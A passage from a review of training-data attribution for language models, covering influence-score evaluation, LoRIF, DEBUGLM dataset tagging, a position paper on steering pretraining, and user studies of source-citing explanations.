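With the two gradient-based rankings, the usual rules did far worse than random choice. The coverage rule did better than taking the top ten, but still much worse than random choice. It worked well only with BM25, which does not measure influence.

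These results may reflect the score as much as the examples. Because the weights must sum to one, the score penalises any example with a very long gradient, however relevant it is. In the example above, a single training example with a gradient of (40, 20) scores −19 decibels because its gradient, though in exactly the right direction, is ten times too long. An example with a gradient of zero, from which a user could presumably learn nothing, scores exactly 0. The near-zero scores of the least influential examples therefore don't justify showing those examples to users.

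Schoenegger and Roth also checked the score by training the models for one more step on the chosen examples. If the examples supported a response, this step should make the response more probable than a step on random examples would. The score hardly predicted the result over all selections (a correlation of 0.09), but it did better among selections that scored above zero (0.58). The coverage rule's gain of two or three decibels on the gradient-based rankings therefore falls in a range where the score seems to mean little. Its gain on BM25 is more credible, although the researchers acknowledge that examples with similar wording may have had little or no influence during training.

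They tested none of these selections on people, and say that showing whether examples are useful to users would require dedicated studies.

### A language model as the judge of relevance

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used a language model in a role that a study of explanations might have given to human readers. LoRIF compresses the gradients of training examples so that a program can store them and search them for each new response. The researchers applied it to OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B, with up to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They did not cover the much larger body of text from the first stage of training.

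For each model, they took 1,000 responses and retrieved the training example estimated to have influenced each response most. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated each example's relevance from 1 for "completely irrelevant" to 5 for nearly identical. It also rated the examples retrieved by LoGRA, an earlier method that compresses the gradients it stores less.

| | LoRIF's average rating | LoGRA's average rating | LoRIF better | LoGRA better | Tie |
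|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 3.04 | 2.49 | 35% | 8% | 57% |
| Apertus-70B | 2.91 | 2.24 | 41% | 9% | 50% |

LoRIF clearly found more relevant examples, though their ratings were only in the middle of the scale. The researchers checked influence separately by training the model for one more step on the retrieved examples. LoRIF's examples raised the probability of the response more than LoGRA's did.

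Claude Haiku 4.5 only had to say whether two texts were related, which is easier than making the user's decision, as language models had to do in the rerun of Chen and colleagues' study. Its ratings can't show whether seeing the example would help a reader notice a mistake in the response.

### Training a model to name its sources

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to name the dataset behind a response rather than individual training examples. During training, each question and answer appears both in its ordinary form and with a special marker before the question and a tag for the dataset after the answer. A developer can later put the marker before a question to get an answer followed by a tag, while ordinary users see only the answer.

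The researchers used five datasets, including one of medical conversations and one of questions that invite common misconceptions. On new questions from the same datasets, a model based on Llama-3-8B identified the correct dataset 95.9% of the time, and a model based on Qwen-3-8B 95.7%. A classifier with about a billion parameters, trained only to sort text by dataset, did slightly better, at 98.0% and 98.6%.

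The classifier's success makes the tags harder to interpret. The classifier had no part in writing the answers, so it must have recognised what each dataset's material looks like, and the tagged models could have done the same. A tag counts as correct if it names the dataset the question came from, even if the model could have answered just as well without that dataset. To rule out recognition by style, Mo and colleagues turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, and the tags remained mostly correct. But the model could still recognise the subject from the question. A better test would be to retrain the model without a dataset and see whether the answers tagged with it change.

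A tag doesn't give the doctor a case to compare with her patient's. She might learn that an answer about moles came from a set of online medical conversations, which would be a reason for caution. But she couldn't see whether any of those conversations resembled her question. The researchers designed the tags for developers, who usually fix a problem by removing or reweighting a whole dataset.

### Explanations meant for developers

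Developers are also the intended readers in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a November 2026 position paper by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues. They argue that the "distinctive utility" of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data "is explanation". Methods that take less compute can already rank documents by how much they are likely to improve a model. Attribution could show which property makes the documents useful, and developers could then look for that property in new data. They accept that their position fails if rules found this way don't beat the other methods for the same total compute. They report no experiments of their own.

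They write that estimating that a document contributed to a behaviour doesn't establish why it did, and that a pattern people can understand may not be the one the model depends on. Their main example comes from earlier work on toxic language, in which removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced that output by no more than 10%. The documents' scores had mixed toxic passages with ordinary function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the earlier researchers targeted the toxic passages within documents, toxic output fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. A person who read the top-ranked documents and assumed that each was there for its toxic content would often have been wrong.

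Some evidence suggests that developers want this kind of explanation more than other users do. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment, then surveyed 31 model developers. They found that developers were the main group with a use for training-data explanations and generally preferred groups of examples to single ones. The researchers asked about needs but did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

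Some tools already serve this group. *LLM Attributor* (2024) presents software that lets developers select words in a generated text and see the training examples behind them. They can also edit the text and see how the examples change, much as the physicians did with heartbeats.

### Evidence from users

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to judge a language model's output while looking at the model's training data. The closest work tests the search results. *DataDignity* (2026), for example, measures how often the true source of a response is among ten candidates that a human inspector would review. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't measure the quality of the explanation.

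Several recent studies showed people sources, but these were documents that supported a response or that a system had looked up to write it. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared two responses to the same question, one better than the other, before and after seeing explanations. Naming the sources increased trust more than the other explanations did, but only for factual or technical questions. People's trust didn't always match the quality of the responses.

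*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links the claims in an answer about research papers to evidence from those papers. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this display than with a simpler one, but their reliance on its answers did not differ significantly. The lower trust may have been justified, since the display could expose errors.

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine. Labels naming a source were among the best-rated displays, but the differences between displays were small and largely disappeared once participants learned which answers were correct. Participants rated correct answers as only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, 3.78 compared with 3.63.

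These results apply only partly to training documents. A system that looks up sources chooses them for their relevance to the question, so a reader can reasonably check the answer against them. A training document may influence the response without being relevant to the question, or it may match the response word for word but be fiction. People might trust such documents too much because they look like citations, or dismiss them because they look irrelevant.

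OLMoTrace would make it fairly easy to test whether training documents help people spot errors more than other relevant text does. One group could judge a set of true and false statements with the matching training documents beside them, and a second group could judge the same statements with equally relevant pages from an ordinary web search. If both groups caught the same number of errors, any benefit would come from having something relevant to read, whether or not the model had trained on it. A third group with no documents would show whether there was any benefit at all.
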